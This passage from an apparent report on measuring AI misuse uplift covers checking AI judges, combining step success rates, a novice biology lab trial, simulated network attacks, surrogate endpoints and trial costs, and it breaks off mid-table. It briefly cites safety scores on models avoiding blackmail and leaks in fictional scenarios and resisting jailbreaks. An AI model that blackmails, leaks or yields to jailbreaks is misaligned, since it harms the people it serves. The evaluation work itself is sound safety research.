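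Human experts have similar trouble. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared experts' reviews of research ideas with reviews of the same ideas after researchers had carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that, before execution, ideas from a language model averaged 6.00 for effectiveness and ideas from people averaged 4.83. Afterwards, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The later difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the AI ideas may not have been worse, but their apparent advantage had disappeared. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work. Experts who grade an attack plan also see only the idea, and nobody will carry out the plan to check their grades.

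### How to check a judge

These results suggest a procedure that starts with the cheapest checks:

1. **Plant errors.** Take answers that are known to work, change one detail so that the step would fail, and count how often the score falls. Make harmless edits to other copies as well, because a judge that marks down every edited answer would appear to catch every error.
2. **Score known-good answers.** Include correct answers from people and published sources. If they score below a model's less reliable answers, the judge is rewarding something other than correctness.
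3. **Control for length.** Find out how often the longer answer wins, and compare answers of similar length.
4. **Compare with experts.** Have experts rate the answers before they see the judge's verdicts, then compare the ratings answer by answer.
5. **Compare with executed outcomes on stand-in tasks.** Have solvers follow the answers, check the results with a program or an instrument, and calculate how often a successful answer had scored higher than a failed one.

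The last comparison should be between answers to the same task. Otherwise a judge could seem to predict success only because easy tasks get higher ratings and more successes. Diks and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores with how often repeated runs succeeded. The correlation was 0.36 across all tasks and 0.34 after they removed differences between tasks, so task difficulty explained little of the correlation.

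Kaunismaa and colleagues took the first four steps. They tested the rule of choosing the longer answer, and they also controlled length in their main experiments by prompting models for answers of similar length and discarding those that were much too long or short. Otherwise, a model could have scored better just by writing more, since a longer answer has room for more keywords and looks more detailed.

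*LabCompiler* (2026) reached the fourth step with a judge that scored repairs to harmless laboratory protocols and answers to other lab tasks. Experts re-scored samples of the answers, and their totals were within two percentage points of the judge's. This is encouraging, but totals can match even when the judge scores some answers too high and others too low. The experts also used the judge's rubric, so they and the judge could both have missed anything it left out.

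The fifth step has so far been done only for harmless work such as data analysis, software and research projects. Nobody appears to have published it for a judge of hazardous biology or chemistry, even using safe laboratory stand-ins. This is a large gap because developers rely most on written plans and expert ratings in those fields.

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest place to start, because existing benchmarks already run the exploits that agents submit. Testers would only need to have a judge rate each exploit beforehand. For laboratory work, they could collect several dozen suggested repairs to a harmless protocol, including some that the judge rated poorly, and have staff try them all without knowing the ratings. If staff tried only the highly rated repairs, testers would not learn how many of the poorly rated ones work.

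Testers would need to repeat at least the less demanding steps for each new model whose answers they want to grade. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge's accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers, so a judge that passed these checks on an older model's answers could fail them on a newer model's.

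## From single steps to the whole task

A harmful task is often too long, dangerous or expensive to test from start to finish, so most evidence on uplift concerns single steps. A developer deciding on a release needs to know how much a model raises the chance that the same person completes all of them. If success at one step has no connection with success at the others, that chance is the product of the separate success rates. For five steps at 80 per cent each, it is

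0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so a solver who usually succeeds at each step still fails at the whole task two times in three.

Real steps are rarely so even. Suppose one step succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the other four succeed 90 per cent of the time. The whole then succeeds about 20 per cent of the time, and the value of any help depends on which step it improves:

| Change | Success at the whole task | Relative gain |
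|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| One strong step becomes certain | 22% | One ninth |
| All four strong steps become certain | 30% | About half |
| The weak step improves from 30 to 60% | 39% | Doubled |

The weak step is the limiting step, because doubling its success rate would raise the chance of finishing the task more than perfect answers about every other step would. More generally, raising a step's success rate from p to 1 multiplies the chance of finishing by 1/p, so information about a step that half of all solvers already complete can at most double that chance.

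Small gains on single steps can also compound. If a model raises the success rate on each of five steps from 50 to 60 per cent, the success rate for the whole task rises from about 3 to 8 per cent, which is a 2.5-fold increase but a gain of less than five percentage points. A trial with 50 people per group would usually miss a 10-point gain on any one step, so researchers could test all five steps separately, find no significant uplift on any of them, and miss the gain on the whole task.

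### Why multiplication goes wrong

Multiplication is exact only if each rate after the first comes from solvers who have already passed the earlier steps:

P(whole task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Success rates from separate tests of each step put only loose limits on the success rate for the whole task. If 80 per cent of solvers pass each of five steps, anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent could pass all five. The figure is 80 per cent if the same fifth of solvers fail every step, and 0 if a different fifth fail each one.

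When skill carries over between steps, the success rate for the whole task is higher than the product of the rates for each step, because someone who works carefully at one step will probably do so at the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which one hidden condition decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If the condition holds in 10 per cent of campaigns, a tester who starts a new campaign for each of two steps will see 10 per cent success at both and predict 1 per cent for the pair, but the true rate is 10 per cent because any campaign that succeeds at one step also succeeds at the other.

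Errors that surface late have the opposite effect. Each layer of a wedding cake may look level enough, but the finished cake may still lean. If testers give every baker perfectly level layers for the stacking step, bakers will do better on the separate steps than on the whole cake. Something similar happened in the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, where one person in each group passed every daily check but still had no detectable product. Steps also compete for time. A novice who spends six of eight weeks on the first step has two weeks left for the rest, while separate tests might allow eight weeks for each step.

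Retries raise the chance of finishing a task, and how much they help depends on how much progress is lost after each failure. If a task has five steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a single run through all five has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. With a total of 30 attempts at individual steps, the chance rises to between 4 and 5 per cent if every failure sends the solver back to the first step, and to 97 per cent if the solver keeps every step already passed.

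Most tasks lie somewhere in between. A novice who spoils a cell culture has to restart that task but still has the DNA assembled the week before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that in such cases, the longest stretches of steps without a safe stopping point matter most. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance of success, a step on its own takes about 10 attempts, but three steps that must succeed in a row take about 1,000. To establish that the risk is very low, testers should therefore spend nearly all their runs on the stretches that an attacker would still rarely complete within the available attempts, and divide those runs about evenly among the steps.

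### The steps in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues had to combine step probabilities before their laboratory trial began, because they needed to decide how many novices to recruit. They used pilot simulations to set a success rate for each of the three core tasks, and assumed that people who did well with the cells would also tend to do well at producing virus. The results were very different from the plan:

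| | Planned, internet | Planned, with models | Actual, internet | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| The three rates multiplied | 13% | 31% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planned success rate for keeping cells alive was nearly right for the internet group, but the other two planned rates were more than three times the actual rates. The researchers expected models to help most with assembling DNA and planned for a gain of 27 points, but the model group finished about 3 points behind the internet group.

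Multiplying the actual rates doesn't correctly predict how many people finish either. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, describes success at the core sequence as a product of the success rates for its tasks. On that basis, two or three people in the whole trial should have finished, but nine did.

One reason is that nobody in the trial could attempt virus production before succeeding with the cells, so everyone who produced virus had passed both tasks. Differences in ability probably account for much of the rest. In the internet group, 5 of the 9 people who produced virus also assembled the DNA, compared with 14 of the 76 people in the whole group.

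The published rates also imply how many people were left after each requirement, which shows where the model group lost its lead:

| Participants who succeeded at | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| (Everyone assigned) | 76 | 77 |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 | 53 |
| The cells and virus production | 9 | 14 |
| The cells, virus production and assembling DNA | 5 | 4 |

The model group is ahead until the DNA task is included. About half of its relative lead in virus production arises because more of its members succeeded with the cells and could attempt the next step. Among people who had succeeded with the cells, 26 per cent of the model group and 21 per cent of the internet group went on to produce virus. Randomization doesn't ensure that these two subgroups are comparable. If models helped some weaker participants past the cell task, those people would lower the model group's success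 rate at virus production and make the models look less useful there than they were.

### Ahead at almost every step

Across four of the tasks, the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. The exception was finishing the DNA task. (Active Site reports 16 of 17, apparently because it leaves out the five steps of the RNA task, which isn't part of the core sequence.) The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

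This pattern is less impressive than it sounds, partly because eight of the 22 steps record only that someone started a task, began the work or requested materials, whether or not they got anything right. The choice of steps also matters. Before the trial, the researchers registered one intermediate milestone for each task. For virus production, a marker protein had to appear in more than 25 per cent of cells, and 10 people in each group reached that milestone. The list of 22 steps uses a 5 per cent threshold instead, and the model group was ahead on that step. But the model group also led at the other three registered milestones, by 75 to 65 per cent for the cells, 29 to 24 for the DNA and 18 to 9 for the RNA, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers drew up the longer list.

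A lack of time may partly explain why the model group was ahead at so many steps but did not have more people finish. Half of the model group had succeeded with the cells by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach the same point, which left little time for virus production in an eight-week trial. A longer trial would probably have turned some of this progress into finished tasks. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the DNA task opened early and did not depend on the cells. People with models requested their first materials for it sooner and still did not finish it more often.

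Chance could also be responsible. Multiplying the step rates gives the model group a 1.6-fold advantage on the core sequence, which falls within the trial's 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the step data and the main result don't contradict each other. Even the reversal in the last row of the table could be due to chance. If models made no difference to the DNA task, a gap at least this favourable to the internet group would appear about one time in five among the people who had produced virus.

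The remaining explanation is that the models didn't help with the limiting step. They helped most clearly with the cells, but 55 per cent of the internet group managed that step without them, so even perfect help there could have multiplied the chance of finishing the whole task by only about 1.8. More than four-fifths of each group didn't get past assembling DNA, and the models gave no visible advantage in completing it. With nine successes, the trial can't rule out chance, but a later analysis of what participants did makes this explanation more convincing.

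### One step, coded two ways

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and from RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the DNA task. They reviewed the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, and neither choice takes manual skill.

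In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Many of them, however, had asked for several pieces, of which the correct ones were only a part, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis counted the pieces that each person used in their last attempt:

| Model group, DNA task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | 77 |
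| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose correctly | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on stage | 21% (12 of 56) | Up to 41% (12 of 29) |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the explanation for the failures changes. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. The original coding attributes 4 of those failures to a wrong choice, which leaves 44 (92 per cent) that could be due to poor work at the bench. According to the reanalysis, 31 people had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, so at most 17 of the failures (35 per cent) were due to bench work alone.

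Any forecast of how much better models will help novices depends on why novices fail. A better model could correct a novice's wrong choice without making the novice more skilful, but it won't help much with a lack of manual skill until it can teach that skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that hands-on success could be "as high as" 41 per cent. The people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at bench work, in which case correct advice would have helped fewer of them finish. If all 60 had chosen correctly, about 25 would have finished the DNA task at the same 41 per cent success rate, but the number would have stayed at 12 if none of the 31 who actually chose wrongly could do the bench work. The true number is probably in between, so correct advice could still have produced a considerable gain.

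There is good evidence that the models caused some of the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice in the transcripts. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". But these counts cover only the model group, and we would need the same counts for the internet group to learn whether the models made people's choices worse or just failed to improve them. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison used the lenient coding.

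The finding may already be out of date for current models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. Novices write many such prompts, so both changes should raise the share of novices who reach the bench with a workable plan. Another trial would be needed to measure how many of them would then succeed.

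Future trials could avoid the coding problem by recording what a solver uses in each attempt instead of what it requests. They would also need a better way to find bad advice. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti lists finding wrong answers in hundreds of pages of chats as an open problem. A trial could start, as this reanalysis did, with the steps that have a single checkable answer, so that a program can compare the model's recommendation with the answer key.

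### Agents that start in the middle

Testers can measure how well an AI agent does each step of a task, even if it almost never completes the whole task. In the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, the tester divides the task into milestones and starts the agent on each part as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The agent attempts each part several times, and the tester multiplies the success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task.

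Testing each step separately is attractive because it takes far fewer runs than testing the whole task. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance at each of five steps. It will complete the chain about once in 400 runs, so 100 complete runs would most likely produce no successes. If the tester instead uses those 100 runs to attempt each step 20 times, about six of the 20 attempts at each step will succeed, which is enough for a rough estimate of that step's success rate.

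Højmark and colleagues tested this method in 2024, along with the expert-help method. They found that this method's estimates varied less than those from complete runs but were too low for many tasks. The method assumes a fixed route through separate steps, but in a complete run, an agent may notice an earlier mistake and go back, find a way around a milestone, or use something it learned along the way.

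Prepared starting points can also make the estimate too high. An expert's half-finished work is likely to be tidier than the agent's own, which makes the next step easier than it would be in practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' guarantees depend on an assumption about how prepared and real starting points compare, and more runs from the same prepared points can't test that assumption.

### Chains in simulated networks

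Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, let testers run a whole chain of attack steps. The results can differ sharply from those for single steps. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on ExploitGym's single exploits was only 12 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but in AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in no runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

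Long chains of steps can produce jumps like this without any sudden change in ability. If a model's success rate at each of 20 independent steps rises from 80 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing all of them rises from 1 to 82 per cent. Endurance is another possible explanation. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs typically took more than a day, and a test of single exploits reveals little about whether a model can keep track of its work for that long. Results from a single network can't distinguish between these explanations, and because of AISI's configuration error, even this chain omitted the first step, the break-in from outside.

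The first level of hints in *AgentCyberRange* improved web attacks but not attacks deeper inside the network, so it didn't help with the limiting step. A tester who tried those hints only on web attacks would have found clear uplift but been wrong to assume that it extended to the rest of the attack.

The step that limits an agent may also differ from the one that limits a person. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a human uplift study commissioned by AISI, focuses on attackers below expert level. Such people might get stuck on steps that an agent completes in minutes, or recognise a dead end that an agent keeps exploring. Step rates from agents shouldn't be used in calculations about people without checking that the same steps are hard for both.

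### When one step is enough

Results on a single step are better for ruling out success on the whole task than for predicting it. No matter how the steps depend on one another, solvers can't complete a task more often than they complete any one of its necessary steps. If at most 5 per cent of solvers with the model's answers can pass such a step, at most 5 per cent can finish the task. This limit applies only to solvers like those tested, and only if there is no way around the step and the test allows as much time and as many attempts as an attacker would have.

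Testing one step can also be enough if the others are nearly certain to succeed. If four other steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time, the success rate for the whole task is about 96 per cent of the rate for the tested step, so that step's uplift ratio is a good estimate for the whole task. Testers can usually ignore the other steps, too, if they only want to know which of two sets of answers is more useful for the same step.

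Testers who want to publish a success rate for a task with several hard steps need to run the steps as a connected chain, especially when each step uses the product of the last. The Active Site trial didn't fully do this even for its core sequence. For safety, Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically separate and supplied the DNA that participants needed for virus production, so a mistake in assembling DNA could not spoil the later work. The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent are the shares of people who passed three separate tests, and a connected chain might have had a lower success rate.

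Testers could use a chain of harmless tasks to study how much the connections between steps matter. At each step, they could randomly give half the solvers a checked input and let the other half continue with their own output from the previous step. The difference in performance between the halves would measure the effect of errors carried forward. People who had failed the previous step could also receive checked inputs, but be counted as a separate group, so that they still provided data on the later steps.

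Testers could also vary the stage at which participants can use a model. Some would have it only while choosing materials, others only at the bench, and others throughout. If those who had it only while choosing materials did nearly as well as those who had it throughout, most of the uplift would come from better choices. This design needs more participants than a two-arm trial, but choosing materials doesn't require a laboratory, so hundreds of novices could attempt that step each time a new model is released. A sharp rise in correct choices would be a good reason to run the whole sequence again.

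## Fitting cheap scores to outcomes, and what validation costs

Whether a cheap score can stand in for a trial depends on which of these questions it has to answer:

- Which model is stronger? The tester compares the scores of different models.
- Which set of answers helps more? The tester gives the same solver different information.
- Which solver will succeed? The tester compares people or agents who have the same information.

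A leakage test has to compare sets of answers, but most of the evidence on prediction comes from comparing models. A score can work well for one comparison and be useless for the other. For example, a quiz about baking would probably predict which home bakers get a level cake, because experienced bakers tend to do well at both. But the answers that raise quiz scores most may not be the ones that help bakers fix the most cakes.

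In the trial at Active Site, for example, Hong and colleagues measured participants' nonverbal reasoning, and people with higher scores were more likely to keep their cells alive. The odds ratio was 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the model group, although only the internet group's was statistically significant. The score helped to predict who would succeed, but the researchers found no sign that the benefit of having a model depended on it (P = 0.90).

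Even a solver's own results can be a poor guide to how they will do under different conditions. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with an AI assistant and later without it. Those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31).

### Ranking models with cheap questions

Cheap questions can rank models fairly well. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted how 14 language models would score on four agent benchmarks, using only questions from 19 cheaper tests. Those tests contain about 60,000 questions on skills such as reasoning, planning and following instructions, and the method selects 100 of them for each agent benchmark. The prediction is a weighted sum:

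predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each x is the model's score on one selected question, and the weights are the ones that best reproduce the agent scores of models already tested. With 100 weights and so few models, many sets of weights would fit those models perfectly, and most would predict a new model badly. The method reduces this problem by combining the 100 scores into a few before fitting. It also fits the weights to many random resamples of the agent tasks, so that chance results on a few tasks affect them less.

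To check the method, Song and colleagues left out one model, chose the questions and weights with the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model. The costs below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answering questions with web browsing and tools | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% | $0.38 |
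| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% | $1.19 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repairing software, with screenshots and diagrams | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% | $1.89 |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% | $0.98 |

The predictions had an average error of 3.8 points and an average rank correlation of 0.81. Most of the cheap questions cost about a cent or less, so predicting the scores cost less than 1 per cent as much as running the agents. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but the lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' scores on it were close together.

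These results are a limited guide to misuse uplift because all the tasks are harmless, no person takes part, and 14 models is a very small sample. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for a new model that differs from the ones used for fitting. An average error of 3.8 points is small when models differ by 20 points, but it would hide the effect of a set of answers that raises an agent's success by four points.

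Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, even though the benchmark's software repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so those questions did little to tell the models apart. The chosen questions are fine for ranking models, but if an agent learned to solve visual puzzles from a set of answers, its predicted score for repairing software would rise even if its repairs were no better.

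Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used a simpler predictor, each model's combined score on two well-known knowledge tests, and compared it with the model's success at 40 simulated customer-service tasks. Across 20 models, the rank correlation was 0.60, although with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The knowledge score had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. A knowledge test can't predict by itself how much hazardous information a model gives away, because that also depends on what the model is willing to answer.

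Their audit also shows that testing only a few models can easily produce a false pattern. Two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value.

A ranking of models may not carry over to the people who use them, either. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they had. They worked faster with newer models, taking about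 8 per cent less time for each year of progress. A forecast based on the models' own scores would have correctly predicted this gain in speed, but it would also have predicted a gain in quality that did not occur.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. In one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for a fifth of patients to die, but only about six for a fifth to relapse or die. Trials that measure relapse can therefore finish much sooner. These trials use relapse as a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers expect the surrogate to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome it replaces.

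*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains that a surrogate has to pass two tests. At the individual level, patients who do better on the surrogate should also do better on the final outcome. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. The trial-level test requires several randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, because each trial supplies only one data point.

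Some surrogates predict individual patients' outcomes well but treatment effects poorly. Some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery have no detectable tumour left by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, they relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a drug's effect on how many patients became tumour-free explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. By contrast, in eight trials of a different kind of treatment, the effect on relapse explained 85 per cent of the variation in the effect on survival.

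The same could happen with the bakers. Suppose 60 per cent of bakers who pass a quiz bake a level cake, and 20 per cent of those who fail do. Giving bakers the quiz answers then raises the share who pass from 30 to 70 per cent. If knowing the answers is what makes the cakes level, the share who bake a level cake will rise from 32 to 48 per cent. If the quiz merely identifies experienced bakers, that share may not rise at all. Data from bakers without the answers would look the same in both cases.

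Buyse and colleagues describe two other ways a surrogate can fail at the trial level, and both seem possible in leakage tests. First, a treatment can affect the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. For example, a set of answers could raise a quiz score with ten correct facts and ruin the work with one wrong value. Second, people can react to the surrogate. Doctors may treat patients more aggressively if some tumour remains, which narrows the gap in survival between a good drug and a poor one. Similarly, a solver who notices that the model's answers are thin may search harder elsewhere.

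A treatment can even improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial of drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Researchers gave the drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743, hoping to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes a similar result in osteoporosis, where fluoride made bones denser but fractures became more common.

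A surrogate that once predicted outcomes well can stop doing so. In advanced bowel cancer, treatments' effect on tumour growth explained 98 per cent of the variation in their effect on survival across ten trials, but only 46 per cent across 22 trials in a later analysis. Buyse and colleagues attribute such declines partly to better treatments that patients receive after their tumours grow. Solvers are gaining better tools too, so a proxy score calibrated on last year's agents may be much less predictive for this year's.

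According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, the German medical agency IQWiG considers a surrogate valid only if the lower confidence limit of its trial-level correlation exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to about 72 per cent of the variation. For surrogates in the middle range, researchers can calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a real effect on the outcome. Testers of AI models could similarly report how far a judge's rating has to rise before they would expect any rise in task success.

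### How many trials would a forecast need?

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for forecasting the uplift ratio U has this form, where BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each coefficient β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in its benchmark score. Different dangers would need different benchmarks, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological misuse and exploit-writing tests for attacks on computers.

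Predicting uplift has an advantage over predicting agent scores, because uplift is already a comparison with a baseline. But the regression still compares models, so a developer can't use it to determine which of two sets of answers from the same model leaks more.

Vaccaro and colleagues don't say how accurate the regression has to be. A developer could borrow their threshold for stand-in tasks, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that forecasts explain more than a quarter of the variation in new cases. But with an R² of 0.25, the typical forecasting error is only 13 per cent smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, because √0.75 is about 0.87. Their appendix instead recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06 and makes the error 3 per cent smaller. Neither threshold seems strict enough for deciding whether to release a model.

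There is hardly any data for a regression. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine past evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, and only five provide values of U. The task with the most values has four, which cover only three models. A straight line will often pass close to three points even if benchmark scores are unrelated to uplift.

The number of trials needed depends on how good the forecast really is. The following estimates are for a regression with a single benchmark, and assume that each trial tests one model and measures its uplift exactly. They give the number of trials for an 80 per cent chance of showing that R² exceeds 0.25:

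| True R² | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 75 |

Medical guidance suggests similar numbers. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* cites a minimum of ten trials for testing a surrogate at the trial level. Ensor and Weir (2019), in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, simulated a surrogate with a true R² of 0.90. With five trials of 60 patients each, the typical confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.00. With 30 trials of 300 patients each, it ran from 0.67 to 0.96, so even 9,000 patients would usually have been too few to meet the German standard.

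Real trials also measure uplift imprecisely. For the core sequence at Active Site, the log of the ratio had a standard error of 0.65. The ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues give for Anthropic's trials range from 1.32 to 2.5, which are 0.64 apart on the same log scale. If every trial were as imprecise as Active Site's, one trial per model could not reliably distinguish the least helpful model from the most helpful.

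Testing several models in one trial would provide more data points for the money. Merali did this with 13 models, and an earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), did it with 13 models and 300 translators. The translators finished 12.3 per cent faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Sharing a control group also reduces the number of participants needed, since comparing four models takes five groups instead of the eight required for four separate trials. But an unusually weak or strong control group distorts all the estimates in the same direction. Splitting 500 people evenly between 13 models and a control group also leaves about 36 people in each group, which is far too few for an outcome that only one person in 20 achieves.

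Comparing sets of answers costs much less if the solver is an agent. A tester could collect 30 sets, calculate a cheap score for each, and have an agent attempt 40 subtasks five times with every set. Those 6,000 runs, plus 200 at baseline, would cost about $6,200 at a dollar a run. Because each set of answers serves as a treatment, this would be a trial-level test of the cheap score, though only for that kind of agent. Long exploit tasks would cost more per run, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of a human trial.

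### What each kind of test costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, Luca Righetti reports in a post for METR. Creating a good set of questions can be just as expensive. Righetti puts the cost at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, and at $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research.

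Unlike a trial, a question set costs very little to reuse. If 20 models take a test that cost $2.9 million to create, the cost per model is $145,000, whereas a new trial for each model would cost $1.9 million. But a test loses much of its value once it saturates, when most models get nearly everything right. If that happens after five models, the cost per useful result is $580,000.

Righetti makes a related argument about biology benchmarks. Much of their value came from showing that models did worse than experts, which helped rule out serious risks. Models now overtake experts on most new benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials are closer than they appear. A saturated benchmark is also useless in a regression, because new models all score about the same on it.

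A saturated benchmark can still supply tasks for a human trial. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its developers corrected the original tasks, leaving 39, and built a new set of 19. They also ran an uplift study in which people reproduced papers with either an AI agent or ordinary web resources. Reusing benchmark tasks saves some of the work of designing a trial, and researchers already know how well agents do on those tasks without human help.

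Calibration is another cost. Song and colleagues' figure of less than 1 per cent covers only the prediction for a new model, after the fitting is done. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, running one model on all 60,000 cheap questions and all four agent benchmarks would cost about $2,200, so 14 models would cost about $30,000. Song and colleagues were able to take the agent results from a public index, but no such index exists for human uplift trials, and 14 trials at Active Site's price would cost almost $27 million.

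### How many people a trial needs

The size of a human trial depends mostly on how common success is and how small a gain the testers want to detect. For two equal groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, and an average rate of p̄, a standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 is for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For a rise from 5 to 20 per cent, this comes to (0.917 + 0.383)² / 0.0225, or about 75.1, so each group needs 76 people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent power instead, because overlooking a dangerous gain is worse than raising a false alarm. That replaces 0.84 with 1.64:

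| Success at baseline | Success with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 49 | 80 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 | 124 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 719 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 | 470 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 | 280 |

The Active Site trial, with 76 and 77 people in its two groups, was about the right size to detect a rise from 5 to 20 per cent. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take almost six times as many people, or 870 in total. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so the larger one would cost almost $11 million at the same rate. The actual cost would probably be lower, since designing the tasks costs the same however many people attempt them.

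Optimistic assumptions about success rates make a trial look cheaper than it is. Hong and colleagues expected rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, which called for only about 75 people per group. The formula gives that number for a one-sided test with 90 per cent power. The median forecasts for the trial, 12 and 27 per cent, would have required 109 per group with a two-sided test and 80 per cent power. At the internet group's actual success rate, even a tripling of the odds would have had only a 73 per cent chance of reaching significance. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilot studies first to get a realistic baseline. That seems worth the money, because a wrong guess can leave a $1.9 million trial too small.

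Testers also need enough participants to support a claim that a model adds little. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance, because a non-significant result may only mean that the trial was small. If 5 per cent of people succeed in both groups, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 235 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gain of five percentage points or more.

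### A staged budget

These costs suggest using cheap scores on everything, agents on a sample, and people at regular intervals to check whether the cheaper tests still predict anything. Suppose a developer wants to test 1,000 sets of answers in a year:

| Stage | What the developer tests | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scores | 100 questions for each of the 1,000 sets, at 1 cent a question | $1,000 |
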